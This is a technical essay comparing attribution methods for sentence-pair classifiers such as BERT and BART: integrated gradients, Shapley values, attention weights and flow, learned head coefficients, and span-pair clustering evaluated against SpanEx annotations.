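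Cutting each word into a thousand slivers and adding all the slivers in random order shows how the two methods are connected. When half the slivers have been added, about half of "crowd" and half of "lonely" are present, so nearly every order stays close to the diagonal of the square, and the total contribution of a word's slivers, averaged over the orders, approaches its integrated gradient. When whole words are added, the input moves along the edges of the square, and the Shapley value averages the two possible routes. The edges and the diagonal give the same scores whenever the output is a sum of products with no word repeated within a product, as in the first row of the table.

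Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit very differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, where the first input goes from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. The first input is smaller all along the straight path, so integrated gradients give it all the credit, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

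They also prove that the straight path is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. The Shapley value also meets this condition, by averaging over many paths, so the proof doesn't single out integrated gradients among all methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly points out that the various uniqueness proofs for integrated gradients all fix in advance the class of methods they consider.

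### The number of steps

For a real network nobody can solve the integral exactly, so the software averages the gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,d} \approx (x_{i,d} - x'_{i,d})\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{i,d}}$$

With ten steps in the two-word example, the points are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The average of their squares is 0.385, so "crowd" scores $4 \times 0.385 = 1.54$ and "lonely" scores $8 \times 0.385 + 1 = 4.08$.

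| Steps | "crowd" | "lonely" | Sum | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 13.00 | 160% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.08 | 5.62 | 12.4% |
| 25 | 1.41 | 3.83 | 5.24 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.35 | 3.71 | 5.06 | 1.2% |
| exact | 1.33 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 0 |

With a single step and a baseline of zero, the formula is the older method of multiplying each input by its gradient. The sums are too high because the gradients rise along the path and the formula takes each gradient at the far end of its interval. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at both ends of each interval, gives 1.34 and 3.68 with the same ten intervals, for a sum of 5.02. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses this rule with 64 steps.

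Completeness lets users check the scores in a way that few other methods allow. Sundararajan and colleagues advise comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the output, and adding steps if the two don't match. They aimed for an error below 5% and needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model.

A small error in the sum may not matter much for a ranked list. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) explained a BERT sentiment classifier with 50 and then 250 steps. The gap between the sum and the true change fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness, measured on the top 20% of words, rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses ten steps at exactly the points above, and warns that its scores usually concentrate on the most recent token.

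### The baseline

A zero vector, a padding token or a mask token can serve as the baseline for an absent word, and each defines a different path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the model's output is close to zero, and they chose zero vectors for text. A zero vector does not correspond to a word, but they argue that training leaves unimportant words with short vectors, which makes zero the natural limit as a word's importance decreases.

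Enguehard objects to the padding token as a baseline because its embedding is untrained and could lie close to a meaningful word by chance. The mask token is trained to stand in for any word, so ideally its embedding is no closer to one word than to another. He compared the two baselines on three models and three sets of film reviews, and integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness with the mask token in all nine combinations. The comparison looks fair, since the scores of a method that uses no baseline hardly changed between the two rounds.

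The argument for using masks as the baseline depends on how the model was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes it for a diffusion language model, which is trained to generate text by filling in masks. Models that generate one token at a time have no trained equivalent of the mask, and the paper describes zero vectors and padding as unfamiliar inputs for them. BERT falls in between. Its pre-training included masks, but always alongside other words, so a premise and hypothesis made entirely of masks would still be an unfamiliar input.

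Three-way classification adds a difficulty because the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction sum to 1, so the baseline cannot have an output near zero for all three. Suppose a classifier gives neutral a probability of 0.6 for a pair made only of mask tokens and 0.95 for the real pair. The token scores then account for only 0.35 of the prediction, and the other 0.6 comes from the baseline.

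The baseline can either keep or replace special tokens such as the classification token and the separator. Replaced tokens take a share of the total, while kept tokens score exactly zero because they are the same in the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start and end markers when they explained the translation model, and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that process both text and images, keeps its whole prompt template fixed in its baseline.

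### From embedding dimensions to words

BERT-base represents each token with 768 numbers, so the 21 words of the race-car pair get 16,128 scores. The usual way to get one score per word is to add up its 768 scores, which preserves the sign and completeness. Another way is to take their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, which is never negative and does not preserve completeness.

Combining a word's scores by their norm instead of their sum can reverse a ranking. Suppose one word has scores of 3 and −3 in two embedding dimensions, and another has scores of 1 and 1. Their sums are 0 and 2, but their norms are about 4.2 and 1.4. The norm ranks the first word higher because both of its dimensions have large effects, even though those effects cancel out in the sum.

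Summed scores can still be negative, and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* handles these by taking their absolute values. When the model predicts contradiction, this would move a word that strongly supports entailment towards the top of the list, where a reader could mistake it for a reason for the predicted label.

Sun and colleagues say they integrate gradients with respect to each token's embedding, but their description omits the baseline, the number of steps and how they combine the embedding's dimensions. Their results therefore apply to one of several versions of integrated gradients, and another might do better or worse on the same models.

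### Paths that stay closer to real text

Since a straight line runs through points that are not words, several researchers have tried to bend it. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, build the path out of points close to real words:

1. Start at the real word and list its nearest neighbours in embedding space.
2. Choose one neighbour as an anchor, for instance the one that needs the least adjustment in the next step.
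3. Adjust every dimension of the anchor that does not lie between the real word and the baseline, so that the path never doubles back.
4. Record the adjusted point, move to the anchor and repeat.

The points on this path lay closer to actual words. For BERT on one set of film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.302 to between 0.173 and 0.249. Sanyal and Ren report better scores than integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and annotators also preferred the new explanations. But choosing neighbours carefully contributed little. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the entire vocabulary, one of their models still got about 90% of the improvement on IMDB film reviews.

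Enguehard sees a different problem in changing all the words together. Even if every point is close to a word, the words at one stage of the path may form a sentence with another meaning. His sequential version moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and keeps all the others fixed. This is attractive for a sentence pair because "lonely" would always be scored with the complete premise present.

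The table gives Enguehard's comprehensiveness scores for BERT, where higher is better.

| Method and baseline | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, padding | 0.235 | 0.117 | 0.201 |
| Integrated gradients, mask | 0.345 | 0.302 | 0.307 |
| Discretized, padding | 0.292 | 0.192 | 0.267 |
| Discretized, mask | 0.287 | 0.207 | 0.293 |
| Sequential, padding | 0.393 | 0.352 | 0.360 |
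| Sequential, mask | 0.392 | 0.364 | 0.390 |

The discretized path beats the straight one when the baseline is the padding token, as Sanyal and Ren found, but loses when the baseline is the mask token. The same reversal occurs for the other two models. Much of the straight path's apparent weakness therefore probably came from using the padding token as the baseline.

The sequential version does best here, but it is less new than it looks because, apart from approximation error, it ranks words exactly as masking them one at a time would. Enguehard shows that a word's scores, summed over its dimensions, equal the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked. Two runs of the model are enough to compute this difference, without any gradients. In the two-word example, the method gives "crowd" 4 and "lonely" 5, a total of 9 for an output of 5, and it gives two redundant words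 zero each. Its success in a test that removes words is unsurprising, because its scores measure the effect of removing each word.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another curved path through points near real words. It reports better results than existing methods on almost all metrics in sentiment and question-answering tasks. None of these three papers tests natural-language inference or fact verification.

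Studies disagree on how useful integrated gradients are for large generative models. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models, found them the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that they perform poorly on large language models and take about 20 times the computation of its own method. In its example, they give too much credit to early tokens and obscure the decisive word, "Columbia". Its use of a zero baseline may partly explain this result, but Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, also found the method of little use for showing how models use a supplied text. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that, instead of interpolating words, follows a straight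 line between a layer's activations without the prompt and its activations with it.

### Attention links instead of embeddings

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) scores pairs of tokens by applying the same integral to the attention weights between them. The words stay fixed while the attention weights increase from zero to the values the model used. A link's score is its weight times its average gradient along this path, so a link scores high if it has some weight and the output is sensitive to it. For example, a link to the separator token with a weight of 0.6 and an average gradient of 0.1 scores 0.06, while a link between two words with a weight of 0.05 and an average gradient of 8 scores 0.4.

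Hao and colleagues found that the separator in a BERT model for natural-language inference received a lot of attention but little attribution. In one contradiction prediction, the links between "don't" in one text and "I know" in the other contributed most. They also extracted high-scoring word patterns and used them to attack the model. Adding one such pattern to the premises cut the model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 82.87% to 0.8%, which is good evidence that the model relied on that pattern.

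Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, noticed a flaw in scaling all the layers together. The attention weights in a higher layer depend on what the lower layers produce, so forcing them all to set values distorts the gradients for the lower links. Their *layer-wise attention attribution*, the method that Sun and colleagues use for token pairs, changes one layer at a time:

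$$\mathrm{Attr}(A_l) = A_l \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_l(\alpha A_l)}{\partial A_l}\, d\alpha$$

Here $A_l$ holds the attention weights of layer $l$, and $F_l(\alpha A_l)$ is the output when that layer uses the scaled weights and the other layers compute theirs as usual. $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Ye and colleagues add the scores over all layers and all heads (the parallel sets of attention weights within a layer) to get one score per pair.

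They tested whether explanations can predict how a question-answering model will respond when the text changes. One question asked whether two films were both documentaries, and the model answered yes. Ordinary integrated gradients highlighted "documentary" in both descriptions, as if the model had compared them, but the model still answered yes when "romance" replaced either or both. Across 50 yes-or-no questions, layer-wise attribution correctly predicted whether the answer would change in 84% of cases, compared with 72% for both integrated gradients and SHAP and 66% for the all-layers version. Its lead over integrated gradients and SHAP is only six questions, and each method used the cut-off that suited it best. On 276 questions with misleading sentences added, the layer-wise and all-layers versions scored almost the same, at 70.0% and 69.4%, and both did better than integrated gradients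 on single tokens, at 61.6%.

The scores for links and the scores for embeddings measure different things. Within one layer, the link scores add up to the change in the output when that layer's attention goes from zero to normal, with every word present throughout. Adding up 12 layers counts overlapping effects repeatedly, so the total doesn't correspond to any single change in the output. Zero attention is also an odd starting point. Each token's attention weights normally sum to 1, so a layer with zero or half attention never occurs in practice. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) questions whether zero attention is a neutral state, because information still flows through the connections that bypass attention.

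In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the integrated-gradients scores start from missing words for single tokens but from missing attention for pairs, whereas the Shapley scores for both come from removing words. If the integrated-gradients pairs do better or worse than the single tokens, the cause could therefore be the pairing or the change of method.

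## How attention weights score a token

Attention weights are the proportions in which a language model mixes information from different tokens. The model computes them whenever it processes a text, so an explanation based on them takes only one run, whereas Shapley values and integrated gradients take many. But a weight only scales a token's vector, so a token with a large weight still contributes almost nothing if its vector is close to zero.

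### Queries, keys and values

Each attention head multiplies every token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ determine how much of $j$'s value goes into the new vector for $i$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \mathbf{o}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, \mathbf{v}_j$$

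Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and $\mathbf{o}_i$ is the head's output for token $i$. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1.

Suppose the classification token's query gives raw scores of 2 for the separator, 1 for "lonely" and 0 for "crowd". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the weights. The sizes of the value vectors are also made up for this example.

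| Token | Raw score | Weight | Size of value vector | Weight × size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "lonely" | 1 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.73 |
| "crowd" | 0 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.36 |

The separator has the largest weight but makes the smallest contribution. This would fit Hao and colleagues' findings in their BERT model, where the separator received much attention but little attribution. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed accounting for the size of the transformed vectors. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists this as one of several corrections to raw attention.

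Multiplying the attention weight by the size of the value vector still doesn't show which label a token supports. More attention to "lonely" raises the contradiction logit if the token's value vector pushes the final vector towards contradiction, and lowers it if the value vector pushes the other way. The weight is 0.24 in both cases, so like the absolute values of integrated gradients, it doesn't show the direction of the effect. The weights also sum to 1 whether the model is certain or undecided, so unlike Shapley values and integrated gradients, they don't add up to any change in the output.

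Attention weights in late layers are also hard to interpret because a position no longer represents a single word. By the twelfth layer, the model has mixed information from both sentences into the vector at the position of "crowd" eleven times. A large weight on that vector may reflect information from "people", or even from "lonely".

### From 82,944 weights to a ranked list

BERT-base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. With the classification token and two separators, the race-car pair has 24 tokens if each word counts as one, so each head computes 576 weights and the whole model computes 82,944. Sun and colleagues use a small part of them:

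1. Select the most important head in the last layer.
2. Score each token by the weight between it and the first token, which in BERT is the classification token.
3. Score each pair of tokens from different texts by averaging the weights between the two.

The choice in step 2 makes sense for BERT because the classifier predicts the label from the classification token's vector. Step 3 is harder to justify. In the last layer, the weights between "crowd" and "lonely" affect only the new vectors for those two words, which BERT's classifier does not use. Setting all the weights between words in that layer to zero would not change the prediction, as long as the classification token kept its own weights.

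The attention-based pair scores for BERT therefore come from a part of the network that has no influence on the label. They could still be informative if the last layer tends to connect the same words as earlier layers, whose connections do affect the label, but that correlation would need testing. The span pairs have the same weakness because they are built from the pair scores.

The method comes from Ray Choudhury and colleagues, who chose the top layer, reasoning that its attention determines the final representation before classification. That is true only of the classification token's weights. They tested the resulting span pairs on models of the BERT family. The pairs preserved the models' accuracy significantly better than random phrases did, but the random phrases did much better on comprehensiveness. Taking scores from unused connections might well produce this second result, although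 the clustering could also be responsible.

Sun and colleagues do not say whether the last layer they use for BART is in the encoder or the decoder. If it is in the encoder, the weights between words do matter, because the decoder uses the vectors of all the words. But BART classifiers normally read the label from the decoder's last token, so there is less reason to score words by their connection to the first token.

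### Choosing the head

Ray Choudhury and colleagues did not average the attention heads because different heads capture different relations between words. They tried two ways of finding the most important head.

The *classifier weight* method cuts the classification vector $\mathbf{c}$ into as many slices as there are heads, which for BERT-base means 12 slices of 64 numbers, and treats each slice as one head's contribution. It then selects the head $h$ with the highest value of

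$$\sum_{i \in h} \operatorname{sign}(c_i)\, w_{k,i}$$

where $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the weight vector of the predicted label. The actual contribution of a slice to the logit is $\sum_{i \in h} w_{k,i}\, c_i$, so the method keeps the sign of each $c_i$ and ignores its size. This can change which head wins. Take one slice with weights of 1 and 1 and vector entries of 0.1 and 0.1, and another with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and entries of 2 and 2. The method gives them 2 and 1 and selects the first, although it adds only 0.2 to the logit and the other adds 2.

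Another problem is that a standard BERT layer mixes the outputs of all the heads, through a further matrix and a feed-forward network, before they reach $\mathbf{c}$. The third slice of $\mathbf{c}$ is therefore not the output of the third head, and the method may be choosing heads more or less arbitrarily.

The alternative, *scalar mix*, freezes the fine-tuned encoder and trains a new classifier on a weighted sum of the slices. The slice with the largest learned weight identifies the head. This method relies on the same match between slices and heads, and selects one head for the whole model, regardless of the input or prediction.

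The choice between the two methods matters because a head's attention weights are the same whichever label one wants to explain. The predicted label influences which head supplies the scores under the classifier weight method, but has no influence under scalar mix. With scalar mix, asking why the model chose contradiction would therefore produce the same list as asking why it did not choose neutral. Sun and colleagues say they follow Ray Choudhury and colleagues in selecting a head, but do not say which of the two methods they used.

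### The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, researchers had presented attention weights as explanations for several years with little testing. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and SNLI.

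Their models were simpler than BERT. A recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word, and a single attention layer combined these vectors into one. For SNLI, the hypothesis supplied the query, and only the premise words received attention weights. In the race-car pair, "crowd" would get a score but "lonely" would not, so the SNLI results cover only one of the two sentences that a token explanation normally scores.

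Jain and Wallace compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when one reverses the other. On SNLI, the average τ between attention and gradients was between 0.31 and 0.33 for the three classes. A τ of 0.31 means the two rankings agree on about 66% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Between attention and leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed, the averages were 0.16, 0.36 and 0.34. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

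They also replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately. On SNLI, this raised τ between attention and gradients to 0.57–0.59, which suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the recurrent network mixes information across words before the attention layer. The comparison is probably the most useful part of the study for anyone working with BERT, which mixes information across words in every layer.

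Jain and Wallace tested whether different weights lead to different predictions by changing only the weights and keeping the word vectors fixed. For one film review, the model gave "waste" the highest weight and classified the review as negative, with an output of 0.01. They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction is misleading, since one could equally have highlighted "was".

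Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding standard. They tested only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the attention layer, not how those vectors relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final classifier again. Their data were questions sorted by topic and three sets of reviews, with no sentence pairs.

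Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random item, which supports attention weights as a measure of importance. But in 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the decision of the models discussed in most detail. This may be partly because a document often contains several sentences that are each enough to classify it.

Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of a ranking until the decision changed, treating a ranking as better if it needed fewer removals. Ranking by attention was often better than ranking at random. However, for 10 of the 16 models whose encoder combines information across words, ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight needed fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half of the test cases. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance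 even by this modest standard.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that a prediction may have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights doesn't disqualify the original. They also objected to how Jain and Wallace found the second set. A trained model must use the same parameters to produce the weights for every input, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and adjusted them freely for each text. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that a model could learn to produce the substitute weights.

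Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- Replace the learned weights with equal ones. If the model performs just as well, its attention isn't doing much and there is little to explain.
- Train the same model with several random seeds to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Freeze the weights of a trained model and use them in a simpler diagnostic network. If they carry information about which words matter, that network should benefit.
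- Train a complete model to produce different weights while making the same predictions.

Even when the last test produced reliable substitutes, they performed worse than the original weights in the diagnostic network, so the original weights held some information about the words that the substitutes lacked.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, showed that one should not assume the highest-weighted word is the reason for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights can still be informative, but that one has to test them for each model and task. The objection about detached weights does not undermine Serrano and Smith's removal tests as a measure of what the final classifier depends on.

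Later work has weakened some of the evidence from Jain and Wallace's correlations. *Order in the Court* compared attention with several other attribution methods on single texts and text pairs, using a recurrent network and a transformer (the family that includes BERT). In most cases, none of the methods agreed with each other, and the paper argues that rank correlation cannot measure the quality of an explanation. This seems right, since a low correlation shows that at least one of the two rankings is inaccurate or that they measure different things, but not which. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the debate rely mainly on experiments, and cites a 2022 overview that found that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

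### Attention flow and the Shapley value

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that attention weights cannot be Shapley values, except in the degenerate case where no token receives more attention than another. Shapley values must add up to the payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention. Each token distributes weights that sum to 1, so it adds exactly 1 to any coalition it joins, and its Shapley value must be 1. But tokens usually receive unequal amounts of attention. If three tokens each distribute their attention in proportions of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as in the example above, the amounts received are 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. Input embeddings lead to a similar contradiction, because they receive attention without distributing any.

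*Attention flow*, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, treats the network as a system of pipes whose capacities are the attention weights. An algorithm computes the maximum flow from the input tokens to a later layer. Suppose the classification token assigns weights of 0.5 to "lonely", 0.3 to "crowd" and 0.2 to itself. In the layer below, these three positions assign weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to the input token "crowd". Each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flow from "crowd" alone could reach 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7, although its direct weight in the upper layer is 0.3. *Attention rollout*, from the same paper, instead multiplies the weights along each route and adds the products, which gives 0.15 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.35.

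Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that attention flows are Shapley values if the players are all tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. Tokens in one layer are parallel, so blocking one removes only its own outflow. A token therefore adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, and that amount is its Shapley value. The proof fails for players in different layers, because blocking a token in a lower layer reduces the flow through those above it. Attention rollout does not produce Shapley values, even when all the players are in the same layer.

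The contrast between attention weights and attention flows is weaker than it sounds. Any fixed list of scores gives the Shapley values of the game in which a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' scores. Flows are Shapley values in much this way, because the proof computes them once on the full input and never recomputes them for a smaller coalition. Attention weights would also be Shapley values if the proof computed them once and counted the attention each token receives. The proof excludes them because it counts the attention each token gives, and redistributes that attention when a token is absent.

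The choice of payoff also matters. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend reporting attention flow alongside other explanations, partly because one can compute it exactly in reasonable time, and they suggest that total flow reflects the model's confidence, though not whether its prediction is correct. But the calculation uses neither the value vectors nor the labels, so the separator in the earlier example could receive a large flow while contributing almost nothing to the prediction. The Shapley axioms guarantee a fair division of the flow, but a reader wants to know how the tokens affected the probability of contradiction.

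### Learning which heads to use

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) start from the same observation as Ray Choudhury and colleagues, that some heads are more useful than others. Rather than pick one head, they learn a coefficient for every head by removing text and measuring the effect. They apply this method, AT2, to generative models to find which parts of a supplied text influenced the answer.

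The score of a piece of text $s$ is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l} \sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(s)$$

where $A_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that the answer's tokens pay to $s$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, averaged over the answer, and $\theta_{lh}$ is that head's coefficient. Training works as follows:

1. Generate answers to a set of training prompts and record the attention weights.
2. For each prompt, remove every token of the supplied text with a probability of one half, and record how likely the model now is to give the same answer. Repeat this 32 times.
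3. Adjust the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, after a logit transformation.

With 2,000 training examples, this takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Explaining a new answer then needs no further runs. Efficient implementations don't store the attention weights, but even when the software has to recompute them, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of one backward pass.

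Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two models on four datasets of summaries and questions, and tested how a third model's written reasoning influenced its final answers. They used 400 examples from each dataset. They measured how much the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently did better than gradients and the plain average of all heads. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each example, which takes at least 32 runs per example. The plain average did quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, as it had for some models in earlier work.

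Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences. On HotpotQA, deleting low-scoring passages improved the model's answers.

This is good evidence that attention weights contain usable information about the effects of removing text. The comparison somewhat favours AT2, because it is both trained and tested on removals, whereas the plain average is not fitted to them. The result also casts doubt on looking only at the last layer, since the largest coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were in the middle layers and those for the other two models were spread across the network.

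Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test sentence-pair classifiers, but the method would adapt easily. BERT-base would need 144 coefficients. The target could be the probability of one label, which would tie the scores to that label and allow them to be negative. The computation would also be modest. Sun and colleagues explained 12,000 instances per dataset, so 64,000 training runs would average about five per instance.

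AT2 would help less with pairs of words because, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it considers only first-order effects, not interactions between tokens. Like the regression in Kernel SHAP, it therefore cannot represent a contradiction that depends on "crowd" and "lonely" together.

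## How the three methods' explanations differ on SNLI and FEVER

In Sun and colleagues' comparison, a clustering algorithm turns each method's token-pair scores into span pairs. This step affects most of the results because the span pairs also determine how many words the other explanations may contain.

### From token pairs to phrases

Ray Choudhury and colleagues designed the procedure for attention weights:

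1. Make a graph with one node per token, and link every token of one text to every token of the other. The weight of each link is the score of that token pair.
2. Divide the nodes into *communities*, groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
3. Within each community, join tokens that are next to each other in the same text into a span.
4. Pair the spans from one text with those from the other, and score each span pair from the token pairs inside it.

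Step 2 uses Louvain community detection, an algorithm for large networks. It looks for a division with high *modularity*, which compares the link weight inside communities with what one would expect if the links were random:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{W_c}{W} - \left(\frac{D_c}{2W}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $W$ is the total weight of all links, $W_c$ is the weight of the links inside community $c$, and $D_c$ is the sum of the link weights of each token in $c$. This version ignores the direction of links, but the directed version gives the same value when each link has the same weight in both directions.

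In an example with invented weights, four words from the race-car pair have weights of 4 between "crowd" and "lonely", 3 between "car" and "driving", 1 between "car" and "lonely", and 0 between "crowd" and "driving". Grouping "crowd" with "lonely" and "car" with "driving" puts 7 of the 8 units of weight inside communities, a share of 0.88. The share expected by chance is (9² + 7²)/16² = 0.51, so the modularity is 0.37. Putting all four words in one community gives a modularity of 0. The algorithm starts with each token in its own community, moves tokens between communities as long as this raises the modularity, and then merges whole communities in the same way.

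Every token ends up in some community, including words like "a" and "of". A community can also contain "crowd" and "people" but not the "of" between them, which produces two one-word spans instead of a phrase. Ray Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their spans may start or end in the middle of a phrase. Modularity in this form also assumes that no link has a negative weight, but bivariate Shapley scores can be negative, and Sun and colleagues do not say how they handle those.

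The two teams also score span pairs differently. Ray Choudhury and colleagues add up the token-pair scores. Sun and colleagues say they average them, but their formula divides the sum by the number of tokens instead of the number of token pairs. The choice can change the ranking. If each of the 12 token pairs in ("a crowd of people", "a lonely road") scores 0.1 and the single pair ("car", "driving") scores 0.3, summing ranks the first span pair higher (1.2 against 0.3), while averaging over token pairs ranks the second higher (0.3 against 0.1).

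| Scoring rule | ("a crowd of people", "a lonely road") | ("car", "driving") |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Sum divided by number of tokens | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Average per token pair | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Only the true average puts the short pair first. The other two rules favour long phrases, even when their words have weak links.

### The human annotations in SpanEx

Ray Choudhury and colleagues created SpanEx, the human annotations that Sun and colleagues use, to learn which phrases people connect when they judge a pair of texts. Professional annotators first practised on 200 pairs from each dataset. For each pair, they saw the correct label and marked the phrases that justified it, first the longest corresponding phrases and then the shortest. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", the long matches are "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking",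 and the short ones are "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking".

The annotators also named the relation between the phrases. A contradiction had to have at least one pair of antonyms, loosely defined to include "parent" and "child". For an entailment, every part of the hypothesis had to have a counterpart in the premise that meant the same or was more specific, such as "French dinner" for "dinner". For a neutral pair, something in the hypothesis had to be more specific than the premise or have no counterpart there. Software added exact word matches, so the annotators did not have to mark them.

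Annotators often chose slightly different phrases. In SNLI, when matches had to be exact, 52% of the long span pairs were marked by only one annotator. When one shared token in each span was enough, 65% were marked by all three. A method can therefore select a sensible phrase and still fail to match a particular annotator's.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tested whether six BERT-family models relied on the annotated phrases. Removing short spans whose relation fits the label, such as antonyms for a contradiction, lowered the model's confidence more than removing random phrases. Removing the long spans in FEVER generally had no more effect than the random baselines, perhaps because these spans contain a lot of unnecessary text. Long antonym spans in FEVER average 6.5 tokens, compared with 1.4 for short ones. The models relied more on phrases that several annotators had marked.

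This is some evidence that the models use the same words as people, so a faithful explanation should overlap somewhat with the SpanEx annotations. But those annotations explain the correct label, so when BERT or BART gets a pair wrong, an accurate explanation of its mistake may have to highlight other words.

### Giving every explanation the same number of tokens

The top span pairs for each input determine how many distinct tokens the other two explanations contain. Sun and colleagues use the top three span pairs in the faithfulness tests.

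Pairs often share tokens. For example, ("crowd", "lonely"), ("people", "lonely") and ("crowd", "road") contain only four distinct words, so a token-pair explanation may have to include pairs far down its list to match the seven words of ("a crowd of people", "a lonely road"). Its token count may also be off by one, since a new pair can add two tokens at once.

Each form of explanation has a random baseline with the same average number of tokens, made of random tokens, random token pairs or random span pairs. The baselines separate the effect of choosing the right words from the effect of presenting them as single words, pairs or phrases.

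The matching makes the three forms comparable, but perhaps not the three attribution methods. Sun and colleagues say the number of tokens is the same for all methods, yet their formula takes it from one method's span pairs, and Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients produce different span pairs. If each method has its own limit, the tests below remove more words for a method with long spans.

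### Masking the highlighted words

The comprehensiveness test replaces the highlighted tokens with mask tokens, a few more at each step, and records how often the predicted label changes. The original version by DeYoung and colleagues measured the loss of confidence. The new version does not count a fall in the probability of contradiction from 0.99 to 0.51, because the label stays the same.

For token explanations, attention was the most comprehensive method on BERT, and Shapley values were on BART. Integrated gradients were weaker overall, although all three methods' token explanations did better than random tokens. Sun and colleagues report these results in charts without exact values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps.

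The results may differ between the two models because the attention scores use the first token's weights. These weights shape the vector that BERT's classifier takes as input, but they are usually less directly connected to BART's prediction. Attention's good result on BERT therefore may not generalize to other transformers.

Attention's higher score than Shapley values on BERT is more surprising, because a test that masks words should favour a method that also removes words. However, a Shapley value averages a token's effect over subsets of the other tokens of every size, while the test removes a limited number of tokens from the full text. A token that matters mainly when most of the others are missing can therefore get a high Shapley value even if removing it in the test has little effect. Sampling noise in Kernel SHAP could also lower the score for Shapley values.

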